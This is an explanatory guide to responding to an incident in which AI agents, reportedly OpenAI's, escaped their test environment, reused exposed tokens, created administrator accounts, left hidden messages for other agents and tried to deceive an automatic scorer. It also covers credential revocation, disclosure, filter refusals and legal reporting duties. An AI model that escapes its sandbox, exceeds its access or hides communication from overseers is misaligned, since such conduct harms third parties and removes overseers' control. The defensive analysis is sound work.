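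The company should therefore move its copies to storage that no agent can read and then clear the originals. For the bug-fixing agent, the places to clear include the package mirror, build caches, saved notes, unused branches and comments on bug reports. Agents can leave messages in unlikely places, such as the folder names they used on OpenAI's rebuilt proxy. Responders eventually disabled 311 of the proxy's repositories that agents had used to communicate.

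### Revoke credentials in order of reach

A responder may have to replace dozens of credentials in an hour, and the most dangerous should go first.

| Order | Credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signing keys and administrator accounts | Create new credentials and undo the other repairs |
| 2 | Publishing tokens for packages and models | Send code to every user |
| 3 | Keys to cloud services, code and private networks | Move into other systems |
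| 4 | The agent's one-hour tokens | Change one repository until the token expires |

Replacing lesser credentials achieves little if the thief still has a signing key. Responders should also look for credentials and accounts that the agents created. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Earlier that month, agents had obtained proxy access tokens that were valid for a year.

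Some malware, like that in the TanStack attack, could erase files when a token was revoked. In such cases, the developer should disconnect the laptop and copy its disk before revoking the token from another machine. Afterwards, someone should try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. This test would have shown Cline that one of its old credentials still worked.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution. This was sensible because logs rarely show every secret an intruder has read. Replacing credentials more widely will break some jobs, so a company that can't replace them all at once should start with the credentials the compromised machines could reach.

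### Rebuild from clean sources

Removing malicious files one by one is unreliable after an intruder has had full control of a machine. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised. OpenAI went further and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

A rebuild also has to remove the weakness that let the intruder in. Agents soon reached the internet again through another flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt proxy. That flaw was unknown at the time, so it could not have been patched, but a tighter limit on the proxy's own outbound access might have contained it.

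Recovery is harder with agents because the model may have learned the behaviour. OpenAI says the agents that recreated the message board on 8 July had been trained while the old board and the route to the internet existed. Replacing the server did not undo that training. A developer can go back to an earlier version of the model, but a company that rents one usually can't inspect or change its training. The company can still delete the agent's saved notes and restore its instructions, skills and settings from reviewed copies.

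### Check every published package and model

The company should list everything it has published since the earliest sign of intrusion, which may be well before the alert. It can then rebuild each release from reviewed source code on a clean machine and compare the hashes with those of the published files. Some programs produce slightly different files each time they are built, so someone has to examine the differences. For a model, the company can compare the published weights with a copy stored offline. It should withdraw any release that it can't verify.

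The start date of a search through affected accounts can determine what investigators find. In May, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to write to the hub. A search that began in July would miss the May activity, although OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion.

A company that reports a clean result also has to state what it checked. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't prove that the attacker lacked write access. Users would learn much more from "We compared all 14 releases since 1 May with clean builds" than from "we found no evidence of tampering".

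### Tell the people affected

A company has to issue its first notice before it fully understands the incident. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it issued its notice on 16 July. The company had not reached a conclusion about the effect on customers, but it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Dubach considers this the right degree of certainty for a first notice.

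By the end of July the company could report, in a passage that Schneier quotes, that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking benchmarks. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Users need this kind of detail to decide whether to worry, but waiting for it would have left stolen tokens in use for another 11 days.

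Once OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, it disclosed this quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. It had contacted Hugging Face earlier as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July. A company that runs powerful agents should probably check its own logs whenever it reads about an attack by unidentified agents.

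Schneier asks why OpenAI doesn't face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One likely reason is that the law's main offences require intentional access. The worm's author meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

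### Report flaws to their makers

An agent may have discovered a flaw that nobody else knows about, and its notes may have reached hundreds of other agents or a public website, so the software's maker needs to know quickly. The report should give the affected version, the flaw's effect, the date it was first used and who else may have seen the method. A person should confirm the flaw before the report is sent, especially when the maker is a volunteer, because agents can produce more reports than a small project can check.

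OpenAI has a policy for flaws that its systems find in other people's open-source and commercial software, including flaws that turn up while OpenAI is using it. The company reported the first July flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after its responders discovered the takeover of the proxy. It later reported the others and helped JFrog reproduce them and test the patches.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that JFrog protected its cloud customers itself and told those who run their own copies to upgrade. The article claims that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't date that event. OpenAI's agents had been using a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet since May, so the two days can't start from the first attack. They could start from the outage in early July, but agents used another flaw on 8 July.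 JFrog may well have worked quickly once it had a report, but its speed doesn't show how long its customers were exposed.

### Decide who may restart

The people waiting for an agent's work shouldn't decide when the agent restarts. OpenAI restarted its tests quickly after the outage in early July. After 20 July it began approving each kind of work separately, with conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests. OpenAI also plans to specify who can approve a restart, though it named no role in its August report.

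After reading a short written account of the incident's cause, the head of security could decide whether to put the bug-fixing agent back into service. If nobody has found the cause, the agent should come back with less access than before. Its first jobs could run one at a time on an unimportant repository while somebody watches.

### Logs too long for people to read

noze reports that Hugging Face sorted the attackers' recorded actions into 6,280 groups. At a minute for each group, one person would need about 105 hours. The company instead had AI agents rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. By Hugging Face's estimate, this took hours instead of days.

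A model used to analyse incident logs can make mistakes, and an attacker may have planted instructions in the logs, so the model should not be able to access the network or change anything. People should trace its most important conclusions back to the original entries and read a random sample of the entries it classified as harmless. An ordinary text search can also count how often each known credential appears, which provides a check that doesn't depend on a model.

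### When hosted models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, which it did not name. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

The refusals had a reasonable purpose. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Anyone can claim to be a responder, and a model that explains why an attack failed could help an attacker fix it. Hugging Face also writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But the filters don't restrain an attacker who uses an open model, so in a case like this they mostly delay the defender.

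Trusted access would reduce that delay. A provider would verify a security team in advance and relax the filters for its accounts. The team could then use the strongest models without buying hardware, and the provider could still watch for misuse. However, anyone who stole such an account would get the same freedom, and a small organisation might struggle to qualify. Applying during an attack would probably take too long.

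A team that runs a model on its own machines doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. The team's logs also stay private, which matters because attack logs often contain working passwords and customers' data. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The drawbacks are the cost of the hardware and that the best open model may be weaker than the best hosted one.

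An organisation that can afford only one of a self-hosted model and trusted access should usually choose the self-hosted model, because trusted access still sends the evidence to another company. A small firm could instead contract an incident-response company that already has a suitable model. In either case, the team should test the model on an old incident with known answers, to find out before an emergency what the model refuses to do and what it gets wrong.

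### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily until then, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). According to TechTarget, severe incidents include any that introduce malicious code into a product, so a poisoned release would normally count.

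| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of it | Early warning | Early warning, stating whether the maker suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after learning of it | Fuller notification | Fuller notification with a first assessment |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

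If the bug-fixing company learned at 10:00 on a Monday that a product it sells in the EU contained malicious code, it would have to send a warning by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. These reports go through a single EU platform. According to ComplianceHub, the company must also tell affected users without undue delay and explain how they can protect themselves. The rules apply to products already on the market as well as new ones.

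The developer of the free note-taking program would probably have no duty to report. Konvu's *What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires* explains that maintainers of unpaid projects are largely outside the Act. A company that sells a product containing her code counts as a manufacturer and has the full duties. "Open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give a project sustained support, must report to the extent that they are involved with the product, but they don't face fines. Small companies can avoid a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still send the warning.

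The Act is less clear about attacks like the one in July. It defines active exploitation as exploitation by a malicious actor, and no person meant OpenAI's agents to attack anyone. A manufacturer would be wise to report such a case anyway, since it can rarely determine within 24 hours who is behind an attack. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act in July, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding. The Act covers products, so an attack on a purely online service, such as a hub's website, may fall under other EU rules.

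### Incident rules in California and New York

The California and New York laws regulate the developers of the largest AI models, so a company that only uses an agent has no duty under either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally gives them 72 hours.

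California's definition is narrow. It includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, and the agents mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer, so a similar break-in might not qualify, even though it could give an attacker access to thousands of companies' code.

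### METR's call for independent investigations

A report to a regulator mainly establishes what happened. METR also wants investigators to find out why a model misbehaved and whether the developer's repairs address the cause. According to The Decoder, investigators need to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

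Aviation and healthcare already have formal systems that collect detailed reports of near misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. The false container image on OpenAI's proxy was a near miss. A shared record of such cases would help companies that run similar proxies, although they would have to trust that their reports wouldn't be used against them.

METR received only part of the access on its list during the July investigation. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. It shared unredacted transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues praise its openness. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned repairs. The investigators also could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had locked it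 away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents behaved as they did.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report notes. They also say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

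Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope and the final text and can decide whom to invite next time. This is a fair criticism of the terms, but too harsh a judgement of the findings, several of which embarrassed the company. METR took no payment, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, read the transcripts and publish what it found. A public body with a legal right to the evidence would not need that permission.
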